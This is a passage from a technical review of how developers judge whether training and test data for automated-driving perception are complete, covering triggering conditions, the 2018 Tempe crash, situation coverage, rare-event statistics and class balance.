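Few researchers have gone from a list of conditions to measured failures. Zendel and colleagues did so for stereo vision, which estimates distance from the differences between two camera images. Of the 947 entries in their list, six experts judged 289 relevant to the task and 552 inapplicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images. They then looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three popular test datasets and found 34 and 57 in two collections of indoor scenes, and 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. All three datasets lacked many effects that arise in the air, in the sensor or from several light sources at once.

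The experts outlined the hazards in the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the same images. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. The experts had therefore picked out areas that were harder on average. However, the comparison pools all the hazards in a dataset, so it does not show how many of the 76 hazards individually degraded performance. The six algorithms also use hand-written matching rules, and a neural network might have different weaknesses.

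KITTI's correct distances come from a laser scanner, which itself has trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. It provided a correct distance for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines. A condition that impairs the sensor under test may also impair the means of checking it, and developers then lose test data where they need it most. The same problem would affect the low-sun slice, where a labeller who sees only the camera image may miss the same pedestrian as the network.

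Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested two potential triggering conditions, rain and long distance, on neural networks that detect cars in laser-scanner data. The system discards detections whose uncertainty score is above a threshold, and the safety target limits the share of wrong detections among the detections it keeps. They chose a threshold that met a limit in clear weather or at short range, then checked whether it still did so in rain or at long range.

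When each frame counted as a separate piece of evidence, both conditions pushed the share of wrong detections above a loose limit of 10% for at least one of the two uncertainty scores. But neighbouring frames are not independent, because they show the same cars from almost the same position, so each whole recording should count as one piece of evidence. Counted that way, only 5 of 240 tests gave any verdict, and none of the five showed that a limit was exceeded. The tests therefore did not show that either condition degrades the detector enough to break its target.

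Patel and Jung had too little data to draw a firm conclusion. They calculate that, for a limit of 1%, developers need for each condition at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The validation set of nuScenes, one of the two public datasets they used, has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

When frames were counted separately, some thresholds met the 1% limit in the new condition, but they discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A limit on false detections therefore needs to be paired with a limit on missed objects, or a detector could pass by reporting almost nothing.

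### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and that its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

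The system first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". Each time the class changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous five seconds.

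NTSB investigators found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assume a destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It had to use their observed movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In ISO 21448 terms, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk in the dark. This condition exposed a performance insufficiency in the classifier and several insufficiencies of specification in the software that used the classifier's output.

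All of this was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers. Uber also placed no restriction on testing at night. But the system's specification did not include this scenario, and without a requirement, nobody had a reason to find such crossings in the recordings, label them and test on them, however many the fleet had driven past.

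The wrong classes suggest that the training data also had too few people pushing bicycles at night. But more images would have solved only part of the problem, because even occasional changes of class would have erased the woman's track. A useful data requirement would have specified whole sequences of people pushing bicycles, prams and trolleys across unmarked stretches of road, with pass marks for both how steadily the system tracks each person and how often it classifies them correctly.

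Uber later revised its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That is evidence about one scenario that the developers already knew in detail, and it gives much less reason to expect the software to respond correctly to a person pushing a pram.

### Conditions that nobody suggests

Each of these methods finds a condition only if a person thinks of it or a record contains it, and different lists omit different conditions. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues' thirty camera factors leave out reflections that create ghost objects, while CV-HAZOP has entries for ghost images inside the lens and for mirrored scenes that a system mistakes for real ones. Combining lists fills some of these gaps, but no finite list is complete.

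Leaving a triggering condition off the list matters because some failures are not random. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a failure caused by a particular input or a gap in the data can recur with certainty until someone fixes it. If the list lacks the condition that triggers such a failure, the test data may lack it too, and a low average error rate would then not reveal the problem.

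People can also misjudge which conditions a network finds difficult. Patel and Jung found that the share of wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% in rain, but the uncertainty score they examined separated right from wrong detections about as well as in clear weather, although an engineer might have expected rain to make it less trustworthy. Long distance had a much larger effect in KITTI, where the share of wrong detections rose from 34% to 76% and the scores became worse at separating right from wrong detections. The rain result comes from only 24 recordings, with no measure of how hard it was raining, and the rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic. It therefore does not show that rain is harmless, but it is a reason to measure difficulty instead of assuming it.

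The usual reply is to find triggering conditions by examining the system's own errors. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field after release. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which developers flag wrong predictions from deployed vehicles, relabel them, retrain the network and release it again. They report that Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving across more than 100 million autonomous miles. A condition that occurs once in ten million miles would have come up about ten times over that distance. Developers should keep some flagged cases out of training and use them as test data.

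Developers can also search for failures in simulation, where a mistake injures nobody. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that generate layouts with obstructions, clutter and narrow passages for a simulated navigation system. When the system breaks a safety limit, the software records the layout as a new area 3 scenario. This kind of search can find combinations that no engineer would have thought to try, but it is limited to what the simulator can represent. For example, a simulator that does not model reflections from a wet road will never produce the low-sun case.

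Field monitoring does not have that restriction, but it comes after release, so the first example of a new condition may be an accident. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce test driving before release and found none that could fully replace it. ISO 21448 includes an example calculation of the distance required. Monitoring also depends on the error being noticed. If glare makes the detector miss a pedestrian who then waits at the kerb, the car drives past and nothing looks wrong. Another sensor or a slower, more accurate network might catch the miss later, unless the same glare affects them too. Developers can estimate how many errors go unnoticed by having people label a random sample of unflagged footage, but a condition as rare as one encounter in 100,000 will seldom appear in a sample small enough to label by hand.

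## Measuring completeness by situation coverage

A list of triggering conditions helps developers decide what to collect, but it does not tell them how much of the ODD their data cover as a whole. Situation coverage puts a number on this. Engineers define a set of situations that the system could meet, then calculate what share of them a dataset or test suite contains. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed the measure for testing autonomous robots. (This is Heather Hawkins, not the author of the road-sign use case.)

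### Code, requirements and situations

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. It reveals little about a neural network, because the network runs the same lines of code for almost every image. Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that the tests check, so it cannot reveal missing requirements.

Alexander and colleagues give the example of a robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Engineers could test the robot in all three, run every line of code and check every requirement without testing it on snow. Situation coverage starts from the outside world, so an engineer who lists the surfaces the robot could cross might include snow.

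The engineer may also forget snow. Alexander and colleagues reply that listing situations is a very indirect way to write tests, so analysts are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes. They also advise against relying on situation coverage alone.

The worked example uses a simulated car. There are 15 types of junction, depending on which of four directions have a road, and four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian), which gives 60 combinations. In the stricter version, engineers count a combination as covered only when the car has had to respond to that road user at that type of junction, so a lorry elsewhere on the map does not count. Datasets need the same care, because a video that developers tag "rain" based on a weather report may not show rain in any frame.

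### Turning an ODD into a grid

To build a grid, developers choose the dimensions that matter, cut continuous ones such as occlusion into levels, remove impossible combinations and count the cells that remain. An example in AMLAS crosses 43 classes of road sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells

A check of the dataset might then reveal that it has no 40 mph sign, half hidden, in light rain in the early morning.

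Removing impossible cells makes the grid smaller, but each removal assumes that a combination cannot occur. Shahbeigi and colleagues built a grid from six things that can happen to a car's camera in use. Four have two possible states and two have three, giving 144 combinations, of which they kept 108. The reduction matches a rule that a vehicle impact always knocks the camera out of position. That is probably true of a serious crash, but a light knock might loosen a connection without moving the camera, so the rule would need to be justified in a safety case.

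Developers may want to drop situations that are too rare to affect the safety target, but this needs more caution than dropping impossible ones because estimates of rarity will contain errors. Alexander and colleagues suggest that, for a target of one in a million, engineers might need an estimate of one in a hundred million before ignoring a situation.

Another way to keep a grid small is to split it. Shahbeigi and colleagues made five separate grids, for manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the car. These have 252 cells in total, while a single grid of all the factors would have about 81 million. Each cell becomes a robustness requirement. For example, the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under the camera conditions in that cell. But lens scratches are in the use grid and low light is in the environment grid,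 so no requirement covers a scratched lens in low light.

Hawkins's road-sign use case has six features, three with four levels and three with three. Even if every image in the collection fell in a different cell, more than 22,000 of the 74,304 cells would be empty.

### Covering pairs

When the full grid is too large to fill, developers can require only that every pair of levels from different factors appears in the data. For example, heavy rain must appear with each level of fog, each level of glare and so on, but it need not appear with every combination of fog and glare. The table shows how much smaller the task becomes for the road-sign use case.

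| What must appear in the data | Six features | Six features and 43 sign classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every level | 21 | 64 |
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 1,086 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | 8,716 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 |

With six features, each image fills 15 pairwise cells, one for each pair of features. Software testers exploit this overlap with covering arrays, which are tables of test cases where, for any k dimensions, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. Covering all 183 pairs requires at least 16 images, because two of the features have four levels each. A standard 25-row design covers every pair for six features with up to five levels each, so 25 images would be enough.

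Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted this idea to datasets. Their measure, k-projection coverage, lets developers require more data in some cells than in others:

coverage = Σ min(n, w) / Σ w

Both sums run over every possible cell for every choice of k dimensions. In each cell, n is the number of images and w is the number required, which is usually the product of the weights experts give to the cell's levels. If rain has a weight of 3 and darkness a weight of 2, the cell for rain in darkness needs six images. Because the formula takes the smaller of n and w, a surplus in one cell cannot make up for a shortage in another.

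For 20 conditions with three levels each, the full grid has about 3.5 billion cells, but there are only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, which does not match their formula.) Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that finds the combination that would raise coverage the most and generates an image of it in a driving simulator. In a demonstration, the road images varied in weather, curvature, number of lanes, the car's own lane and the presence of vehicles ahead or oncoming. Starting from five images, the tool added six and covered 69 of the 70 pairs, leaving out only the impossible one, a car in the second lane of a one-lane road.

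Those 11 images contain at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations, so pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. The low-sun hazard may be one of these, if the detector fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian is in line with the sun. Developers could cover every pair of these conditions with three kinds of image, none of which would reveal the failure: a pedestrian in front of a low sun on a dry road, a pedestrian well to one side of a low sun on a wet road, and a pedestrian straight ahead on a wet road at noon.

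In the road-sign case, a 25-image test set with complete pairwise coverage would still miss at least 347 of the 847 triples of levels, or about 41%. Each image contains 20 triples, so 25 images contain at most 500. A test set that covers every triple could still miss failures that need four conditions. Pairwise coverage of single images also misses failures that depend on the order of events, as when a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side.

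### Experiments with seeded faults

If situation coverage is a useful measure, tests that cover more situations should find more faults. Three experiments at the University of York checked this by deliberately adding faults to a simulated car's software, a method called fault seeding. Each compared tests chosen to raise coverage with tests generated at random.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) used a simple simulation in which a car had to reach a target without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They divided situations into a grid of 216 cells, with six levels for each of three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 road maps and ran only those that fell in an empty cell, which filled about 170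 cells. In the same computing time, the random method ran 218 maps and filled about 78 cells.

Both methods found all seven seeded faults, but coverage-guided maps revealed an average of 5.05 faults each, compared with 4.50 for random maps. The difference was largest for two faults that affected the car only while it was overtaking. Coverage-guided runs revealed these more often by 16 percentage points, probably because the grid called for some long journeys, which give the car more chances to overtake.

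The experiment could not have shown a large advantage over random testing, because Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to detect and random testing found them all. Even without a seeded fault, about a third of runs ended in an accident, which made it hard to tell what had caused any given accident. In a further test, they found only a weak correlation between a test set's coverage and the share of its runs that revealed a fault (r² = 0.17). But that share measures how likely an average run is to reveal a fault, which need not rise when a test set becomes more varied.

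Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their car used a camera and a neural network to detect another vehicle at a T-junction and brake for it. The grid had 12 arrangements of the two vehicles' routes, plus eight environmental conditions, such as fog and rain, each with six levels. They seeded three faults, one at a time, and ran each method 100 times per fault.

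| Seeded fault | Crashes in 100 random runs | Crashes in 100 coverage-guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car ignores detections with less than 95% confidence | 69 | 58 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Car brakes only when the other vehicle is extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing triggered each fault slightly more often, but chance could explain the differences. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one in the second row would appear about one time in ten.

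The comparison also tested a weak form of coverage. The full grid has about 20 million cells, so 100 runs could fill almost none of it. The generator instead favoured the least-used levels in each dimension, a method that balances individual levels but is not designed to cover pairs of levels.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that the faults had been too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with milder versions. For example, one fault now raised the confidence threshold from its normal 70% to 80%, instead of to 95%. They expected coverage-guided testing to do better, but random testing again revealed more failures. With one of the milder faults, the coverage-guided runs produced 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. A defect in the braking rule is unlikely to have made the car safer, so random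 variation was probably at least as large as the effect they were trying to measure.

Developers cannot use these results to claim that high situation coverage finds more faults than the same effort spent on random tests. But most of the faults impaired the car in nearly every situation, so the results do not show that coverage is useless. For example, a detector with too high a confidence threshold will miss vehicles in many kinds of weather, so almost any mixture of tests will reveal the fault. Coverage should help most when failures are confined to a small part of the grid. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which describes a method for testing driving systems in simulation, similarly argues that evenly spread test cases are more likely than purely random ones to hit failures that form a block or strip. In the York experiments, the two overtaking faults came closest to this case, and coverage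 did help with them.

Even coverage also gives developers a better basis for comparing failure rates between cells. In Tahir and Alexander's random tests, some junction arrangements came up too rarely to give reliable failure rates, and a few of those rates reached 100%. Coverage-guided tests spread the runs more evenly.

More recent work has extended the method to drones. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) simulated a drone surveying a mine, using a grid of five yes-or-no dimensions, which gives 32 situations. They seeded three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and each led to a safety violation. They did not compare the method with random testing. Their most useful finding did not involve a seeded fault. In total darkness, the drone flew some way using its depth camera, then hit a bar. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) describes a later version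 for mining drones that ranks situations by risk, so that engineers test the most critical ones first. This saves computing time, but the results then depend on how well engineers can judge risk in advance.

### Automatic labels and a network's own features

Real driving data, unlike simulated tests, do not come with a record of every condition, so someone has to determine which cell each recording belongs to. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 90,000 short scenes from the vehicles of Nuro, a self-driving company. It used 68 categories of traffic conflict, such as one car turning across another's path, from a large American study of human driving.

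They trained a large vision-language model on 10,000 scenes that a mostly automated tool had labelled, then used the model to label the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels. SCOUT takes as input the features that the car's perception software has already computed, rather than the video. These features are lists of numbers that summarise the sensor data. SCOUT labels a scene in about 7 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

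On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an average precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.79 across the categories. That is good enough to identify the common conflicts in a collection, but risky for deciding whether a rare one is present. If SCOUT wrongly reported some conflict in 1 of every 1,000 scenes, a collection of 90,000 scenes would appear to contain about 90 examples even if it had none. People should therefore check the scenes in any cell that has only a few. SCOUT also depends on the perception software whose data it is checking. If that software misses a motorcycle in glare, SCOUT may not record that the scene contained one.

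SCOUT uses a network's features to assign categories that people have defined. Developers can also measure coverage directly in the features, without these categories. They pass each image through the network, record the outputs of one layer, and treat them as the image's position in a feature space. Images that the network processes similarly end up close together. Developers then divide the space into regions and count how many contain a test image. A simpler version measures the share of the network's units that at least one test image activates strongly.

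This method needs no labels, and it can separate images that differ in ways nobody thought to list. But if the network cannot distinguish a pedestrian in glare from an empty road, it places both in the same region, and images of empty roads will make that region look covered. As with the robot in the snow, the tests cover only the differences that the software recognises. Developers also cannot tell from an empty region what to film, and the regions change whenever they retrain the network.

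Cheng and colleagues doubt that coverage of a network's internal structure brings much direct benefit, because developers cannot assign a meaning to a unit in advance and can only try to work it out afterwards. Their doubt rests on argument rather than measurement. Yildiz and colleagues measured how well SCOUT reproduces labels, which does not show whether poorly covered categories are the ones where a car fails. A developer who wants to rely on feature-space coverage should therefore test it on their own network. One way is to draw many test sets of the same size, measure the coverage of each, and check whether those with higher coverage reveal more distinct failures. The sets must be the same size because a larger set tends to have both more coverage and more failures.

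### From "covered" to "complete"

Suppose that developers report 100% situation coverage. Whether their data are complete still depends on how they drew the grid.

The choice of dimensions matters most. If every image in a fully covered dataset came from a camera with a clean lens, adding "clean or dirty lens" as a dimension would cut the coverage from 100% to 50% without changing any images. In their mine drone example, Proma and colleagues include dust, airflow, moisture and methane in their description of the mine, but none of these is among the five dimensions, so tests could fill all 32 cells without any dust. They acknowledge that their method does not determine how much testing is enough.

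The width of the cells also matters. Grouping two situations in one cell assumes that the system will behave the same way in both. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption a uniformity hypothesis, and argue that a coverage measure is unconvincing without some reason to believe it. For example, the road-sign model fell short of its target above a haze level of 0.5. If one cell ran from 0.4 to 0.8 and all its images were between 0.4 and 0.5, the cell would be full and the model would pass, although it falls short of its target in most of that range. Wider cells also make coverage easier to achieve, and a grid with only one cell is always full. Developers can check the hypothesis by splitting a cell in two and comparing the miss rates, since a clear difference means the cell was too wide.

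Finally, a covered cell may contain only one image. If the detector misses 10% of signs in some cell, a single test image has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. It takes 29 independent images to have a 95% chance of at least one miss. At 29 images per cell, the full road-sign grid needs more than two million images. For pairs of the six features, the total could be as few as 464 if the developers could choose every image to fit the design. Showing that the failure rate in a cell is low takes many more images than detecting a weakness. As with the low-sun encounters, no comparable formula exists for development data.

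A coverage percentage below 100 is even harder to interpret, because the empty cells tend to be conditions that are rare or dangerous to record. A dataset with 95% coverage could have no images of heavy rain at night.

Situation coverage is therefore much better at showing that data are incomplete than at showing that they are complete. An empty cell is a specific gap that a reviewer can ask about. The developers can fill it, show that the situation cannot occur, exclude it from the ODD or explain why the system will be safe there anyway. They still need to justify the boundaries of a full cell, the number of samples in it and the choice of dimensions for the whole grid. The hazard analysis and the list of triggering conditions are the natural places to look for reasons for that choice. If low sun is a known triggering condition and the grid has no dimension for the height of the sun, the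 coverage figure does not measure how well the data cover that condition.

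## Rare cases, balance and the unseen remainder

Filling every cell of a situation grid does not cover situations missing from the grid, and public roads may produce a great many of these. Safety engineers expect traffic to have a long tail, meaning a huge number of kinds of event that are each too rare to appear in most datasets but together happen often enough to matter. These events count towards the remaining risk that developers must assess under ISO 21448. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that not every rare case is difficult for a network, so the size of the tail does not show how dangerous it is.

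### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers may not be able to deal with surprises just by driving the car and fixing each one as it appears. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explained why with two hypothetical cases. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
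| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The developers see about a thousand surprises in either case. With the heavy tail, nearly every surprise is of a different kind, so they make almost a thousand fixes and reduce the rate of surprises by 1%. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles.

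The arithmetic assumes that each fix works and removes only one kind of surprise. But training a network on people pushing bicycles may also help it with people pushing prams, which would make the tail shorter than a list of its contents suggests. A real tail also mixes fairly common surprises with very rare ones, so early fixes should achieve more than later ones. How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes, more cautiously, that a heavy tail could defeat this approach and that vehicles also need to detect when they have met something new.

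Ordinary driving also carries risk. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They also tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation and estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Developers of such a system should start with ordinary driving, because rare cases account for most of the risk only after the common failures are fixed.

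The 90% figure may still hide some rare cases, because a rare case can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and then go, but wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. A crash report might record nothing unusual about either situation.

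### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that learning is hard because safety-critical events are very rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, so most of the data contain almost no information about those events. They do not consider the shape of the distribution's tail essential.

The difficulty arises in the training algorithm. At each step it takes a batch of examples and estimates the gradient, which tells it how to adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss. If one example in a million is safety-critical and a batch holds 1,000, then 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no critical example at all. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that ignores the ordinary examples. If p is the share of critical examples, they prove that

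variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/p) × variance of the estimate from critical examples

For p = 1 in a million, the usual estimate is at least a million times more variable. This factor is inversely proportional to p. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual gradients are typically as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice, but for a pedestrian detector the two are unlikely to hold together. Early in training, ordinary images contribute a great deal because the network is learning from them what a pedestrian looks like. Later they contribute little, but by then their gradients are also much smaller than those from the images the network still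 gets wrong. The factor of a million is therefore better read as a warning about the direction of the effect than as a prediction for a particular network.

Liu and Feng's comparison of imbalance ratios is easier to apply. They report that common examples in safety-critical driving tasks often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for imbalance work for ratios below about a thousand to one. Besides more data, they suggest models that generalise better, noting that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and systems that get into fewer critical situations.

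### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how much is missing from a collection by counting the types of event that appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ events seen

Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* introduces the method with an example about garden birds. Someone who logs a thousand birds may never see a nightingale, although nightingales occasionally visit, so the species on the list cannot account for all of the probability. If a fleet records 10,000 events and 40 types appear only once, the estimated probability that the next event is of a new type is 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

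The method works because each event can be checked against the others. Removing an event leaves no others of its type only if that type appeared once. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 events, so 0.4% of them would have been new given all the others. If another 20 types had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6% for this estimate.

Developers can apply the same estimate to a log of surprises to help tell which of Koopman's two cases they are in. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would be seen only once in a billion miles, so the estimated share of future surprises that will be of a new kind would be close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises logged over that distance would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99%.

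The estimate assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging source. Counting video frames instead of events can make it badly wrong. If a horse on the road appears in 20 consecutive frames, "horse" has a count of 20, and a collection full of one-off encounters appears to have no singletons. If a fleet drives only in summer, the formula provides no information about winter.

The result also depends on how finely people divide events into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen types to types with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. The paper first divides recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then splits these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to get 78 types. This raised the share of the data in types below the threshold, although the recordings were the same.

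Pal and colleagues also grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis and found about 95% of them in groups with fewer than five admissions. They got the same figure when they divided motion data very finely, and concluded that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weak evidence for this, because a coarser division or a larger sample would have changed either figure. Their calculation also uses observed frequencies, so it gives types that never appeared a share of zero and leaves out the unseen part that Good–Turing estimates.

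The Good–Turing estimate does not measure danger. The unseen 0.4% could be unfamiliar litter or people lying in the road. If every event of a new type led to a failure, these would add failures in about 0.4% of events. That upper limit is 4,000 times too high for a target of one failure in a million events. Pal and colleagues add a risk weight for each type, which helps with rare types already on the list, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that has not been identified.

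### Deciding when to stop recording

Recording is expensive, so developers want a rule for deciding when they have enough data. de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, proposed one based on estimation error. From 60 hours of driving by 20 people, they extracted about 2,800 braking events and described each by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. They estimated the probability distribution of these three numbers and the expected squared error of that estimate, which falls as more events are added. Collection can stop when the error is below a chosen threshold.

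The number of events needed depends heavily on what they assumed. For a threshold of 0.003, about 800 events were enough if deceleration was independent of the two speed measures. Without that assumption, they would have needed about 28,000, ten times as many as they had. They suggest a threshold of about 0.001 for analysing edge cases. Extending their two fitted curves that far gives about 54,000 events with the assumption and 13 million without it, or more than 270,000 hours of driving at the rate they recorded. These extrapolations are very rough, but they show how quickly the amount of data needed grows when rare cases matter.

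Common kinds of braking also dominate the squared error, so the measure can stabilize while the data still lack the most violent stops. The measure applies to variation within a known activity. De Gelder and colleagues leave open whether whole classes of scenario are missing, a question they compare to the problem of estimating unseen species.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for judging whether the recorded data is missing any scenario types. It treats the problem like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to complete a set. Developers sort recorded scenarios into types, such as "lane change" and "cut-in", and count how often each occurs. They then add an imaginary type with a frequency of their choice and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They stop collecting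 data if the fleet has recorded more scenarios than the simulation requires and no new type has appeared.

| Frequency of the imaginary type | Scenarios needed for 95% confidence | Scenarios needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 4,608 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 45,930 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 | 510,755 |

These figures are for a highway with 15 known types, all of them much more common than the imaginary one. In that situation the simulation adds little to a simple rule: for 95% confidence, divide three by the frequency. (The rule gives about 300,000 for the last row, so the simulated figures there look roughly a tenth too high.)

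Known rare types make the test stricter. A type that appears once in 50,000 scenarios has an estimated frequency of 1 in 50,000, and the simulation would require about 150,000 scenarios for developers to be confident of seeing it. Developers therefore cannot stop while any type has appeared only once, and with a long tail of rare types they may never be able to stop.

Even when developers meet the criterion, the frequencies involved are not very low by safety standards. If a car meets 100 scenarios an hour, a type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 comes up once every 1,000 hours on average. A car that crashed each time would be far too dangerous to sell. Hauer and colleagues also assume that scenarios are independent and that the driving is diverse, so a long recording of one stretch of motorway would not count.

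The choice of types matters here as it does for Good–Turing. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort highway scenarios into categories and applied the same stopping rule. They describe a trade-off between the quality of the categories and the amount of data needed to call them complete. Their network assigns each scenario to the nearest of a fixed number of categories, however distant. An event unlike anything in the collection would therefore join an existing category instead of revealing a missing one, unless developers also limited the distance.

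### Balance for learning and balance for testing

Developers who have found some rare examples still have to make the network learn from them. They can show rare examples more often during training, discard some common ones, or give mistakes on rare ones more weight in the loss. These methods stop the common classes from dominating but add no new information. If a dataset has 10,000 people on foot and ten in wheelchairs, repeating each wheelchair image a thousand times makes the counts equal, but the network still sees only ten wheelchair users and may memorise them.

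Equal counts also give a misleading picture of how a detector will perform in operation. Suppose a detector finds stop signs in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1% of the frames that don't, as in the road-sign requirements. On a balanced set of 1,000 frames of each kind, it makes 950 correct reports and 10 false ones, so 99% of its reports are right. If one frame in 1,000 on the road contains a stop sign, then in a million frames it makes 950 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so only 9% of its reports are right.

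The network's confidence scores have the same problem. A network trained on the balanced mix may give a score of 0.9, meaning odds of 9 to 1 that a sign is present. On the road, where the odds before looking are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability below 1%. Developers can correct the scores for the true frequencies, or use data with a realistic mix to choose the threshold for reporting a sign.

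A realistic mix has its own weakness, since a small class hardly affects the average. Suppose that a test set contains 10,000 people on foot and 100 in wheelchairs:

| | Finds on foot | Finds in wheelchairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9,900 | 40 | 98.4% |
| Detector B | 9,950 | 0 | 98.5% |

A developer who chose by the overall score would pick the detector that never finds a wheelchair user. Averaging the two class scores would reverse the ranking, but averaging offers less protection as the number of classes grows. With 43 classes, a detector that scores 99% on 42 of them and zero on the last still averages 96.7%. Verification data therefore need enough examples of each important class to test it against its own pass mark. Developers should weight the results by operational frequency only when estimating an overall rate. The development data can have whatever mix trains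 the best network.

### Where rare examples come from

Fleet recordings are the most realistic source, if developers can find the few seconds that matter. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's proposed "shadow mode", which looks for events of interest by comparing what the human driver did with what the automated system would have done, but they found no published details of it. Such a comparison will miss any hazard that both the driver and the software overlooked.

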